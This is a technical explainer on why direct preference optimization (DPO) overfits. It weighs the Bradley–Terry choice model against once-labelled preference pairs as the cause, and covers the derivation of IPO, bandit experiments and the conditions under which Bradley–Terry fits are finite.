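# Does DPO Overfit Because of the Bradley–Terry Model or Because Each Pair Is Labelled Once?

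## How DPO learns from preference labels, and what overfitting means here

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons. Each comparison consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response an annotator, either a person or another model, judged better. Developers use such data late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate good example answers. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model that scores responses, then train the language model by trial and error to write responses with high scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that training the language model on the comparisons with a single loss can replace both steps.

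DPO spread because it is simple to run and takes little compute. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 among the 2025 models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it, but he thinks it is a way to get a good model, not the best one.

On many datasets, DPO can keep lowering its loss by increasing the implied advantage of the preferred response without limit. The parameter meant to keep the model near its starting point does not prevent this. The weakness is well documented, but researchers disagree about its cause. Some attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model, the formula inside the loss that turns rewards into probabilities of choice. Others blame the data, because most pairs are labelled only once, which makes every preference look unanimous.

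### The reward objective and its solution

A policy assigns a probability π(y | x) to every response y to a prompt x. A language model is a policy in this sense, and the reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. Suppose that every response has a reward r(x, y), a number for how good it is. RLHF then seeks the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses drawn from the policy itself. The second term is the KL regularization. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the trained policy favours responses that are rare under the reference policy. The strength β sets the price of that departure. Rafailov and colleagues give two main reasons for paying it: the reward model is accurate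 only near the responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

This problem has an exact solution. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so they merge into one, and maximizing the result is the same as minimizing the average of

log [ π(y | x) / ( π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) ) ].

If the denominator were a probability distribution over responses, this average would be a KL divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero exactly when the two distributions coincide. The denominator does not sum to one, but dividing it by its own sum Z(x) repairs that, and since Z(x) does not depend on π the best policy stays the same. The solution is therefore

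π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The best policy is the reference policy with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. A larger β makes the scaling gentler.

The formula assumes a tabular policy, which has a free parameter for every response and can therefore represent any distribution over responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that language models have far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response. The match between DPO and RLHF that follows from the formula is exact only in the tabular case.

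### From rewards to the DPO loss

Z(x) is a sum over every possible text, which makes the solution hard to use directly. DPO gets around this by working only with comparisons, and for that it needs a choice model, an assumption about how the probability of preferring one response depends on the rewards of both. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the usual one:

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

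The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′, and σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward gap of ln 4 (about 1.39) gives 80% and a gap of ln 99 (about 4.60) gives 99%, but no finite gap gives 100%.

Solving the formula for the best policy for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the reward gap

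Δ = βh, where h = log( π(y | x)/π(y′ | x) ) − log( π_ref(y | x)/π_ref(y′ | x) ).

The log-ratio margin h is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of y over y′. It starts at zero, because the trained policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred y, the DPO loss is

−log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ)),

and training minimizes its average over the dataset. This is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit of the Bradley–Terry model, except that the policy takes the place of a separate reward model.

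In each training step, the gradient pushes the log-probability of y up and that of y′ down, with a weight of β · σ(−Δ). The factor σ(−Δ) is 0.5 at the start, 0.2 when the gap Δ reaches ln 4, and 0.01 at ln 99. It shrinks quickly but stays above zero at every finite gap, so training on a pair whose only label favours y keeps pushing in the same direction.

Some papers, including *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), use τ for the strength that others call β. From here on, β is the strength in DPO, and τ is the strength in identity preference optimization (IPO), the alternative that the same paper proposed.

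### What β controls

If there are only two responses and the reference policy gives each a probability of 50%, the reference log-odds are zero and h is the log-odds of the trained policy. The trained policy then gives the preferred response a probability of σ(h) = σ(Δ/β), so Δ and β together determine the policy.

| Reward gap Δ | Preference under Bradley–Terry | Policy at β = 1 | Policy at β = 5 | Policy at β = 50 |
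|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| ln 4 ≈ 1.39 | 80% | 80% | 57% | 51% |
| ln 99 ≈ 4.60 | 99% | 99% | 71% | 52% |
| 25 | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 99% | 62% |
| infinite | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

As long as the gap Δ is finite, a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model. With Δ = ln 4, the policy produces the preferred response 80% of the time at β = 1 and about 57% of the time at β = 5. An infinite gap divided by any β is still infinite, so in the last row the rejected response has probability zero however strong the regularization is.

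When the reference policy is not uniform, training starts from its odds. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the log-odds under the best policy as the log-odds under the reference policy plus Δ/β. If the reference policy makes y′ ten times as likely as y, a gap of ln 4 at β = 1 turns odds of 1 to 10 into odds of 4 to 10, so y′ is still more likely. A positive margin therefore means that the policy has moved towards the preferred response, but it may still favour the other one.

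### A label is one draw from the true preference

People disagree about which of two responses is better. Azar and colleagues define the true preference p* as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first response of a pair. They treat each label as a single draw that favours the first response with probability p* and the second otherwise. The empirical preference p̂ is the share of labels that favour the first response. Gopalan and colleagues show that with n labels on a pair, the number favouring the first response follows a binomial distribution with mean n · p*. This means p̂ can take n + 1 values from 0 to 1, so a pair labelled once can only have a p̂ of 0 or 1.

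This gives the DPO loss two forms. For one pair, the population loss is

−p* log σ(Δ) − (1 − p*) log σ(−Δ),

and the empirical loss is the same expression with p̂ in place of p*. In both, the full loss is an average over pairs. The slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p* in one case and σ(Δ) − p̂ in the other, so the minimum lies where the predicted preference equals the target. For the population loss this is the gap Δ = log(p*/(1 − p*)), the log-odds of the true preference. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove the general version, for predictors that may assign any value to any pair, with the convention that the log-odds are infinite when the preference is exactly 1.

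If p* = 0.8, a value Azar and colleagues also use, the population loss is lowest at Δ = ln 4, and β determines the resulting policy, as in the table. With only one label, there is an 80% chance that it favours the first response, which makes p̂ = 1, and the empirical loss then keeps falling as Δ rises. If the label favours the second response instead, the loss keeps falling as Δ goes to minus infinity. In either case, the empirical loss has no minimum at a finite gap. The population loss lacks a finite minimum only when p* is 0 or 1, meaning everyone agrees on which response is better.

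More labels bring p̂ closer to p*. Yang and colleagues assume that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for a dataset of N samples. For a tabular policy, though, nothing learned on one pair carries over to another, so what matters is how many labels each pair has. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) expect that number to be one, or at most a few, in many practical situations.

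### Four things that go by the name of overfitting

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches random quirks of the sample and so fits the population less well. Fitting p̂ = 1 when p* = 0.8 is a clear example. Writers on DPO use the word more loosely, for at least four different observations, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

One form of overfitting is a reward gap that grows without limit. Fisch and colleagues report that DPO's implied rewards tend to "trend towards infinite magnitude". An engineer can check for this by measuring Δ on the training pairs, without reading anything the model writes.

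Overfitting can also mean that the policy drifts from the reference policy and β fails to stop it. Azar and colleagues derive this drift from the infinite gap. When p̂ = 1, the best policy gives the rejected response zero probability at any regularization strength. According to Fisch and colleagues, β can slow the approach to that end point but cannot change it. With two responses, as in the table, an infinite gap and unstoppable drift are the same event. With more responses, one can occur without the other. If the probabilities of the two responses in a pair each fall from 10% to 1%, h and Δ stay the same, but 18 percentage points of probability move to other responses.

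"Overfitting" here also covers a fall in the probability of the preferred response. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can drop while both responses become less likely. Suppose both start at 10%, and training takes the preferred one to 5% and the rejected one to 0.5%. The margin rises by ln 10 and the loss falls, but the model now writes the better answer half as often. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They count it as benign when the probability goes to responses about as good as the preferred one, and as catastrophic when it goes to much worse ones. In one experiment, they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, on single prompts to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. In another, they trained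 Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Finally, overfitting can mean overoptimization, a decline in the quality of what the model writes. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that win rates rise and then decline as the policy moves away from the reference policy, often within a single pass through the data. In the same experiments, win rates initially rose while the probability of preferred responses was already falling, so a drop in that probability does not prove that quality has declined.

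The dispute over the cause began with the first two of these, the gap growing without limit and β having no effect. Falling likelihood and falling quality entered the dispute later, and were often called overfitting too.

### The rival diagnoses

Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's overfitting to the assumption that the Bradley–Terry model can replace preferences between pairs of responses with a reward for each response. Under that model, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap, which cancels the KL regularization. On this view, the fix is an objective that does not apply the Bradley–Terry formula to preferences.

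The second diagnosis is that the overfitting comes from the labels. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the usual loss as setting the target probability to 1 for every labelled pair, which only an infinite gap can meet, and makes the same criticism of the separate reward models in RLHF. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) also attributes the problem to applying the cross-entropy loss, the same logistic loss as above, to datasets in which some pairs have many comparisons and others only one. If this is right, the choice model could stay as it is, provided the training targets were closer to p*.

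A third group of arguments concerns responses that were never labelled. A preference dataset covers a tiny part of all possible responses, and the loss constrains only differences between responses in the dataset. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues conclude that many policies can reach the same minimum, including some that put most of their probability on responses no annotator compared.

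## The case against the Bradley–Terry model

Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind first posted their critique in October 2023, the same year DPO appeared. They argue that RLHF relies on two approximations. The first is that a reward for each response can replace preferences between pairs of responses. The second is that a reward model fitted to collected comparisons stays accurate on the new responses the policy generates. DPO avoids the second approximation but keeps the first, which they blame for its overfitting.

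### One objective for RLHF and DPO

Azar and colleagues start from an objective that contains preference probabilities but no rewards. Let μ be the policy that produced the responses in the dataset, and let Ψ be any function that turns a probability into a number and never decreases as the probability rises. Ψ-preference optimization (ΨPO) maximizes

E[ Ψ( p*(y ≻ y′ | x) ) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

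where y is a response from the policy in training and y′ is a response from μ. The first term is high when people tend to prefer the policy's responses to those from μ, and Ψ sets how much each level of preference is worth. The strength τ has the same role as β in DPO. The argument works for each prompt separately, so x drops out of the notation from here on.

Suppose that Ψ is the logit, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), which turns a probability into log-odds. Suppose also that the Bradley–Terry model holds, so that p*(y ≻ y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)) for some reward r. The logit is the inverse of the logistic function, and therefore

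Ψ( p*(y ≻ y′) ) = r(y) − r(y′).

Averaging over y′ leaves r(y) minus the mean reward of responses from μ. That mean is the same for every y, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and the rest is the RLHF objective. Rafailov and colleagues had already proved that DPO's population loss has the same solution as RLHF when Bradley–Terry holds. In that case, RLHF, DPO and ΨPO with the logit all have the same best policy.

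The algebra that solved the RLHF objective works for any other Ψ too. The reward gives way to a score g(y), the average of Ψ(p*(y ≻ y′)) over responses y′ from μ:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(g(y)/τ).

The sign ∝ means the right side still has to be divided by its sum over responses. DPO's reliance on Bradley–Terry is now a choice of Ψ, which Azar and colleagues can change without changing the KL penalty.

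### When everyone agrees

Take two responses and suppose that everyone prefers y to y′, so that p*(y ≻ y′) = 1 and Bradley–Terry requires an infinite gap r(y) − r(y′). The solution above gives the odds of the losing response as

π*(y′)/π*(y) = [ π_ref(y′)/π_ref(y) ] · exp( −(r(y) − r(y′))/τ ).

As the gap grows, the exponential goes to zero for every positive τ, so the best policy never produces y′, even if the reference policy strongly favoured it and the regularization is very strong.

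This argument does not depend on sampling error. Because the true preference is 1, a million labels on the pair would give the same p̂ as a single label. The failure is therefore in the population loss, and better data cannot remove it. Azar and colleagues add that small samples make it worse.

"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" also describes the regularization as weakening when preferences approach certainty. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and a developer wants the trained policy to produce the preferred one no more than 80% of the time. The regularization strength β this requires depends on p*, the true probability that an annotator prefers that response. β must be about 3.3 if p* is 0.99, about 5 if p* is 0.999, and about 10 if only one annotator in a million disagrees. Because the required β grows this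 slowly, a developer who knows p* can compensate for preferences that are almost unanimous, but no value of β is large enough when p* is exactly 1.

Some tasks have unanimous preferences. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies the argument to mathematics, where each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect solution and p* is 1 by construction. The paper predicts that DPO will drive the probability of the incorrect solution to zero. Correct and incorrect solutions share many steps and symbols, so heavily penalising the incorrect one can also lower the probability of text that the correct one needs.

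The experiments by Oh and colleagues give only limited support for blaming Bradley–Terry. One of their baselines raises the probability of correct solutions and lowers that of incorrect ones without using a choice model. On the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it also penalized incorrect solutions too heavily, and accuracy collapsed during training. DPO raised the average accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.8% to 47.9%, more than any other method except the new one they propose, which reached 51.8%. A developer may well want a wrong solution to have almost no probability. The objection to DPO is that β cannot prevent it from pushing probabilities that low in cases where doing so is harmful.

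### Small gains near certainty

Another complaint concerns preferences that are strong but not unanimous. Raising a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.04 to the log-odds, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.70, almost 18 times as much. An objective that adds up log-odds therefore rewards halving the last 2% of dissent about as much as turning an even split into a two-thirds majority, which also adds about 0.70.

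Azar and colleagues say that this "may be undesirable". They also note that maximizing log-odds, which correspond to Elo ratings in game theory, can have counter-intuitive effects even when preferences contain no cycles. In their four-action example, it changes which action comes out best. This criticism of the DPO and RLHF objective can be right or wrong independently of the overfitting problem. A preference of 0.99 still has a finite gap, which β can scale down.

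### Deriving IPO

As a remedy, Azar and colleagues propose choosing a Ψ that stays bounded as the probability approaches 1. The simplest is the identity, Ψ(q) = q, which turns the first term of the objective into the probability that a response from π beats a response from μ. The score g(y) becomes p*(y ≻ μ), the average probability that y beats a response drawn from μ. Because this score lies between 0 and 1, even unanimous preferences can change the log-odds of one response over another by at most 1/τ.

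A developer could estimate p*(y ≻ μ) with a reward model and maximize it by reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. To avoid that cost, Azar and colleagues derive a loss that works directly on comparisons. They begin by dividing the solution for y by the solution for y′, which cancels the unknown sum. In terms of the log-ratio margin, the best policy satisfies

h*(y, y′) = ( p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ) ) / τ.

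A policy that meets this condition for every pair also minimizes the average squared error

E[ ( h(y, y′) − ( p*(y ≻ μ) − p*(y′ ≻ μ) )/τ )² ],

where y and y′ are independent draws from μ. The error is zero at the best policy and cannot be negative. Azar and colleagues prove that no other minimum exists, local or global, as long as μ and π_ref give positive probability to the same responses. As a function of the policy's logits the error is a convex quadratic, and it is flat only in the direction that raises every logit equally, which leaves the policy unchanged.

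The expression still contains p*(y ≻ μ), which nobody has measured. Let I be the label on the pair, equal to 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues show that training can use

E[ ( h(y, y′) − I/τ )² ]

instead. For a single pair the two targets differ: the average label is p*(y ≻ y′), which is generally not the difference between the two scores. They agree only after averaging over all pairs. The reason is that the margin splits into one part for each response, h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′), with u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). When the two squares are multiplied out, the h² terms are identical, and the squared targets do not depend on the policy. Only the products of h with the target remain to be compared. Write s(y) for p*(y ≻ μ). Its average over μ is 1/2, because two independent draws from μ are equally likely to win. With the label as target, the average product is

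E[h · I] = E[u(y) · s(y)] − E[u(y′) · (1 − s(y′))] = E[ u(y) · (2s(y) − 1) ],

and with the difference of scores it is

E[h · (s(y) − s(y′))] = 2 · E[u(y) · s(y)] − E[u(y)] = E[ u(y) · (2s(y) − 1) ].

The products match, so the two losses differ only by a constant.

The last step uses every comparison in both directions. If the annotator preferred y_w to y_l, the ordered pair (y_w, y_l) has the label 1 and (y_l, y_w) has the label 0. Reversing the pair changes only the sign of h, so with h now the margin of the preferred response, the average of the two errors is

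½ [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²).

Dropping the constant leaves the loss of identity preference optimization (IPO), which is (h − 1/(2τ))². The target for the margin h is therefore 1/(2τ), halfway between 1/τ and 0. Training raises the margin if it is below the target and lowers it if it is above. The DPO loss for a pair with one label keeps falling as the margin grows, so it never pushes the margin back down.

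IPO's derivation does not require p* to follow the Bradley–Terry model, but IPO still gives each response a single number, its average probability of winning. The paper notes that this number could serve as the reward in RLHF. IPO therefore still replaces pairwise preferences with rewards, a substitution that the paper's abstract criticizes. Its margin stays finite because the number is bounded.

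### Two actions with a unanimous preference

Azar and colleagues compare the methods on bandit problems, in which there is no prompt and a policy chooses among a few fixed actions that stand for responses. In the simplest case, there are two actions, everyone prefers the first, and both μ and the reference policy choose each action half of the time.

The first action ties with itself and always beats the second, so its average probability of winning is ½ · ½ + ½ · 1 = 3/4. The second action's average is 1/4. The difference is 1/2, so IPO's best policy chooses the first action with probability σ(0.5/τ).

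| Regularization strength | Preferred action under IPO | Preferred action under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 100% |
| 1 | 62.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 52.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 100% |

As τ grows, IPO's policy approaches the reference policy, and as τ goes to zero, it approaches the deterministic policy that DPO produces at every regularization strength. The rows do not compare equal amounts of regularization, because IPO weighs the KL penalty against a probability and DPO weighs it against log-odds. The table still shows that only the IPO column changes with the strength.

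### Three actions with sampled labels

The next experiments use sampled labels and gradient-based training. The policy is tabular, with one free parameter for each of three actions, a, b and c. Azar and colleagues consider datasets with one label for each pair of actions. Apart from the names of the actions, only two such datasets are possible, an ordering in which a beats b, b beats c and a beats c, and a cycle in which c beats a instead.

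DPO and IPO were each trained on the ordering for 18,000 steps with Adam, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement, and every setting was repeated with ten random seeds. DPO converged to always choosing action a, whatever the value of τ. IPO still gave all three actions some probability when the regularization was strong.

Both results follow from the losses. Widening the gaps between a and b and between b and c lowers the DPO loss on all three comparisons, so no finite gaps minimize it. With a uniform reference policy, the IPO loss is lowest when the log-probabilities of neighbouring actions in the ordering differ by 1/(3τ). At τ = 1, the probabilities are about 45% for a, 32% for b and 23% for c. At τ = 0.1, the probability of a is about 96%, so IPO also becomes nearly deterministic when regularization is weak.

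The long training run matters for DPO. DPO's gradient shrinks as the gap grows, but Adam divides the gradient by its recent size, so the parameters keep moving. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit this kind of overfitting.

The experiment changes the loss but keeps the labels fixed. Each pair has one label, so p̂ is always 0 or 1, and we would expect the same result under either diagnosis. To tell them apart, we would have to keep DPO's loss and train on labels closer to p*.

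Azar and colleagues set the cycle aside, but it helps test their diagnosis. The three reward gaps around a cycle always add up to zero, so they cannot all grow. The DPO loss on this dataset is lowest when all three are zero, which leaves the policy at the reference policy for any β. Bradley–Terry rewards cannot reproduce a cycle, but they fit the ordering perfectly in the limit of infinite gaps. Of these two datasets, only the one that the model fits produces an infinite gap, so a poor fit between Bradley–Terry and people's preferences cannot explain it. The gap must be infinite because the formula assigns an infinite gap to a probability of 1.

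### Actions that never win

Azar and colleagues also report that DPO drives the probability of actions that never win a comparison to zero at every τ. They consider this less disruptive than a policy that always makes the same choice, but much more common in practice. When there are many possible responses and few comparisons, most responses appear rarely or only once, and many of those have no recorded win. Because little is known about such responses, they would prefer the policy to stay near the reference there.

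The dataset printed for this experiment does not match the claim. It contains two comparisons, one in which a beats b and one in which b beats a, and c does not appear. On that data, the DPO loss is lowest when a and b have equal rewards, and it has no gradient with respect to the parameter for c. DPO training that starts from the reference policy, where a and b already have equal rewards, would leave the probability of c unchanged. The authors may have left out a comparison that c lost, for instance to b, which would fit their description of the results.

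The claim does not depend on the printed example. If an action has only losses, lowering its score always reduces the DPO loss on every comparison that includes it, so no finite score minimizes the loss. As in the ordered dataset, this happens because the labels all agree and the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens.

### The missing reward model

In the introduction to their paper, Azar and colleagues attribute the overfitting to the Bradley–Terry assumption. When they introduce IPO, they attribute it more specifically to "the unboundedness of Ψ, together with not training an explicit reward function". Ψ is unbounded because it is the logit function, which rises to infinity as the probability approaches 1. The second part is meant to explain why RLHF, which has the same Ψ but does train a reward function, seems to overfit less in practice.

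If every label in the data is unanimous, a separate reward model also fits the data best with infinite rewards. In practice, its rewards stay finite. Azar and colleagues cite earlier work on RLHF in which regularizing the reward model was important, and they conclude that reward models end up underfitted. This protects the policy because the later reinforcement learning step uses finite rewards. If reward model training ends at a predicted preference of 99%, for instance, β can still limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy. DPO fits the rewards and the policy in a single step, so there is no separate stage at which the rewards could stop growing before they affect the policy.

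This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it, because its experiments compare only DPO and IPO. The loss for reward models has the same infinite optimum, as *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* also notes, so the protection would come from incomplete fitting, which DPO can have too. With two responses and the same β, a DPO run that stopped at the same reward gap would produce the same policy.

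An appendix by Azar and colleagues supports this reading. They prove that RLHF and DPO have the same best policy even when preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry, provided that the Bradley–Terry loss has a minimum at finite rewards. The Bradley–Terry loss of a reward function equals the DPO loss of its best policy, so a reward function minimizes the first exactly when its best policy minimizes the second. A separate reward model therefore makes no difference to the ideal solution when a finite minimum exists. If there is none, the outcome depends on when and how each kind of training stops.

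If the explanation is right, the Bradley–Terry model would not be enough on its own to cause severe overfitting. RLHF uses the same choice model and the same unbounded logit, so severe overfitting would also require a training procedure that pushes the logit far towards infinity.

### How later papers describe the cause

Several later papers attribute the overfitting simply to the Bradley–Terry model. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents IPO as a way around the Bradley–Terry assumption and calls it "preference model free". *BPO* (2025) attributes the overfitting to applying Bradley–Terry within DPO when the observed preferences are deterministic. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) describes IPO as a remedy for overfitting in methods that rely on choice models such as Bradley–Terry. These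 papers restate the argument of Azar and colleagues without a new experiment that isolates the choice model, so together they add little evidence.

Other accounts keep more of the original reasoning. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which shares several authors with the original paper, mentions both the problem of optimizing Bradley–Terry rewards and the loss of regularization from dropping the reward model. It links the deterministic policies specifically to the missing reward model.

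Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) write in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* that a typical dataset records one comparison for each prompt, which can lead one to conclude, wrongly, that the preference probability is 1. The Bradley–Terry model then turns that mistaken probability into an infinite reward gap. This argument depends on each prompt having a single label, and the Bradley–Terry model passes the resulting error on to the policy.

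*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the same failure without mentioning Bradley–Terry. It attributes the infinite margin to the shape of DPO's loss, which has no natural stopping point, whereas IPO's squared loss has one. A comparison in the survey by Winata and colleagues fits this account. It writes DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC) as different functions of the same quantity, βh. SLiC uses a hinge loss, max(0, 1 − βh), which is zero once βh reaches 1 and so stops widening the gap there. A loss can therefore have a finite stopping point without IPO's derivation from preference probabilities.

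## The case against single labels

Azar and colleagues' main example of an infinite gap is a preference that everyone shares. In their next example, people disagree and the true preference is 0.8, but they write that an observed preference of 1 is "very possible when we only have a few data points". They add that preferences of exactly 0 or 1 are common in real datasets.

In the second example, the Bradley–Terry model implies a gap of only ln 4, or about 1.39, and the infinite gap comes from the sample. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) make this distinction in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, writing that deterministic preferences "should not be confused with settings that only report a single individual's preference". If only one person has given an opinion, they recommend estimating the preference better, for example from more samples. On this view,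 ordinary maximum likelihood produces the infinite gap because there are too few labels.

### The fitted gap for one pair

Suppose that n annotators label a pair and k of them prefer the first response, so that p̂ = k/n. The slope of the empirical loss, σ(Δ) − p̂, is zero where σ(Δ) = k/n. If the annotators disagree, inverting the logistic function gives the fitted gap:

Δ = ln( k/(n − k) ).

Four votes out of five give a gap of ln 4 (about 1.39), three out of five give 0.41, and an even split gives 0. If all n annotators prefer the first response, the formula divides by zero and the gap is infinite. A single dissenting vote makes it finite, so 99 votes out of 100 give a gap of 4.60.

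The same thing happens with a coin that is tossed once and lands heads. The maximum-likelihood probability of heads is 100%, and any link function that reaches 100% only at infinity can match that only with an infinite gap.

The chance that all n labels agree is p*ⁿ + (1 − p*)ⁿ. The table shows this chance when the true preference p* is 0.8, and the chance that all n labels favour the less popular response. The last column shows the chance that all n labels agree when p* is 0.99.

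| Labels on the pair | All agree, p* = 0.8 | All favour the less popular response, p* = 0.8 | All agree, p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 2 | 68% | 4% | 98% |
| 3 | 52% | 0.8% | 97% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.03% | 95% |
| 10 | 11% | below 0.001% | 90% |

At p* = 0.8, a pair needs 21 labels before the chance that they all agree falls below 1%. With ten labels on each of 10,000 such pairs, a tabular fit would still give about 1,070 pairs an infinite gap. Stronger preferences need many more labels. At p* = 0.99, ten annotators all agree about 90% of the time, although the optimal gap for the population is finite, at 4.60. For pairs like these, collecting enough labels to tell a unanimous preference from a strong one would be unaffordable.

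A few labels can also give a finite gap that is wrong. If the true gap is ln 4 (about 1.39), two labels can give only one finite result, 0, and three can give only 0.69 in either direction. Five labels give the true gap about 41% of the time.

A single label favours the less popular response one time in five. When it does, DPO with a tabular policy drives the probability of the more popular response to zero. This rate of contrary labels is not unusual. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise in 20% to 40% of preference labels from both people and language models, counting ambiguous pairs as well as mistakes.

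No method can recover p* from one label on an isolated pair, because preferences of 0.6 and 0.99 usually produce the same label. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) weights each comparison by how far to trust it, and these weights raise the same problem. The paper concludes that a single binary label cannot determine an intermediate weight without repeated annotations or "further structure", meaning an assumption that links comparisons to each other.

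### Infinite gaps when Bradley–Terry is true

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao separate the two diagnoses in *Iterative Data Smoothing* by making the Bradley–Terry model exactly right and varying only the number of labels. They take three actions with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0 and draw the labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so the first action beats each of the others with probability 0.73. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons between the first and second actions but only one between the first and third.

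The 1,000 labels split roughly 731 to 269, which puts the fitted gap near its true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. The single label gives an infinite gap, which favours the first action with probability 0.73 and the third with probability 0.27. In the second case, a policy trained on these rewards converges to an action with a reward of 0 when an action with a reward of 1 was available. Both pairs have the same choice model, loss and true preference, so the number of labels must account for the difference.

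The paper also cites a standard theorem that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, provided the true rewards are finite and the mix of pairs stays fixed. The assumption of finite rewards excludes Azar and colleagues' case of unanimous preference, where more labels cannot fix the problem.

A second theorem shows that a large dataset does not by itself prevent overfitting, because a rare pair can still have only one label. For any dataset size above 500, there is a three-action problem in which the fitted rewards have an arbitrarily large population loss with a probability of at least 9%. The proof makes one pair rarer as the dataset grows, so that the expected number of comparisons of that pair is always one. The chance of exactly one comparison is then about 37%, and its label is wrong 27% of the time, so the chance of a single wrong label is about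 10%.

These results are about reward models and don't involve DPO, so going back to a separate reward model, as in RLHF, doesn't remove the cause of overfitting.

### When single labels allow a finite fit

Labelling a pair only once leads to an infinite gap if the pair shares no responses with other pairs, but it need not if it does share them. Statisticians worked out the exact condition for an infinite gap decades before DPO.

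In 1957, Lester Ford published the condition under which every probability fitted by the Bradley–Terry model lies strictly between 0 and 1. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, explain it by treating items as teams and comparisons as games. The condition fails if the teams can be divided into two groups such that no team in one group ever beat a team in the other. *Grouped sparse paired comparisons in the Bradley-Terry model* (2011) distinguishes the case where the two groups never met from the case where they met and one group always won.

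If group A won every game against group B, adding the same positive number to all of A's scores leaves the gaps inside each group unchanged and makes every result between the groups more likely. A larger number always improves the fit, so the gap between the groups has no finite optimum. If the groups never played each other, adding the number doesn't change the likelihood, so the data can't determine the gap.

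The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of logistic regression, and Butler and Whelan apply Albert and Anderson's 1984 classification of logistic regression data to paired comparisons. In complete separation, some set of scores puts the winner above the loser in every game. The fitted probability of every observed result can then be made arbitrarily close to 1, and none of the gaps between opponents is finite. In quasi-complete separation, no set of scores orders every game correctly, but some unequal scores order some games correctly and tie the rest, so some fitted probabilities are 1 and others are not. In overlap, any unequal scores put the loser above the winner in at least one game, and every gap is finite.

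Butler and Whelan determine which case applies by drawing an arrow from the winner to the loser of each game. If paths of arrows connect two teams in both directions, the fitted probability that either team beats the other is strictly between 0 and 1. If paths run in only one direction, the fitted probability that the team at the start wins is 1. If no path connects the teams, the data don't determine the probability.

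Azar and colleagues set aside the cycle in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Each pair has one label, so each p̂ is 0 or 1, but the fit is finite because the arrows lead from every response to every other. All three gaps are zero, and DPO predicts 50% for each pair. Reversing the last label, so that a beats c, removes the paths that lead back and makes the dataset separable, although each pair still has only one label.

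Adding a fourth response, d, that loses once to a would turn the cycle into a case of quasi-complete separation. The gaps among a, b and c would stay at zero, but the gap between each of them and d would be infinite. In Azar and colleagues' account, the actions that never win are in the same position as d.

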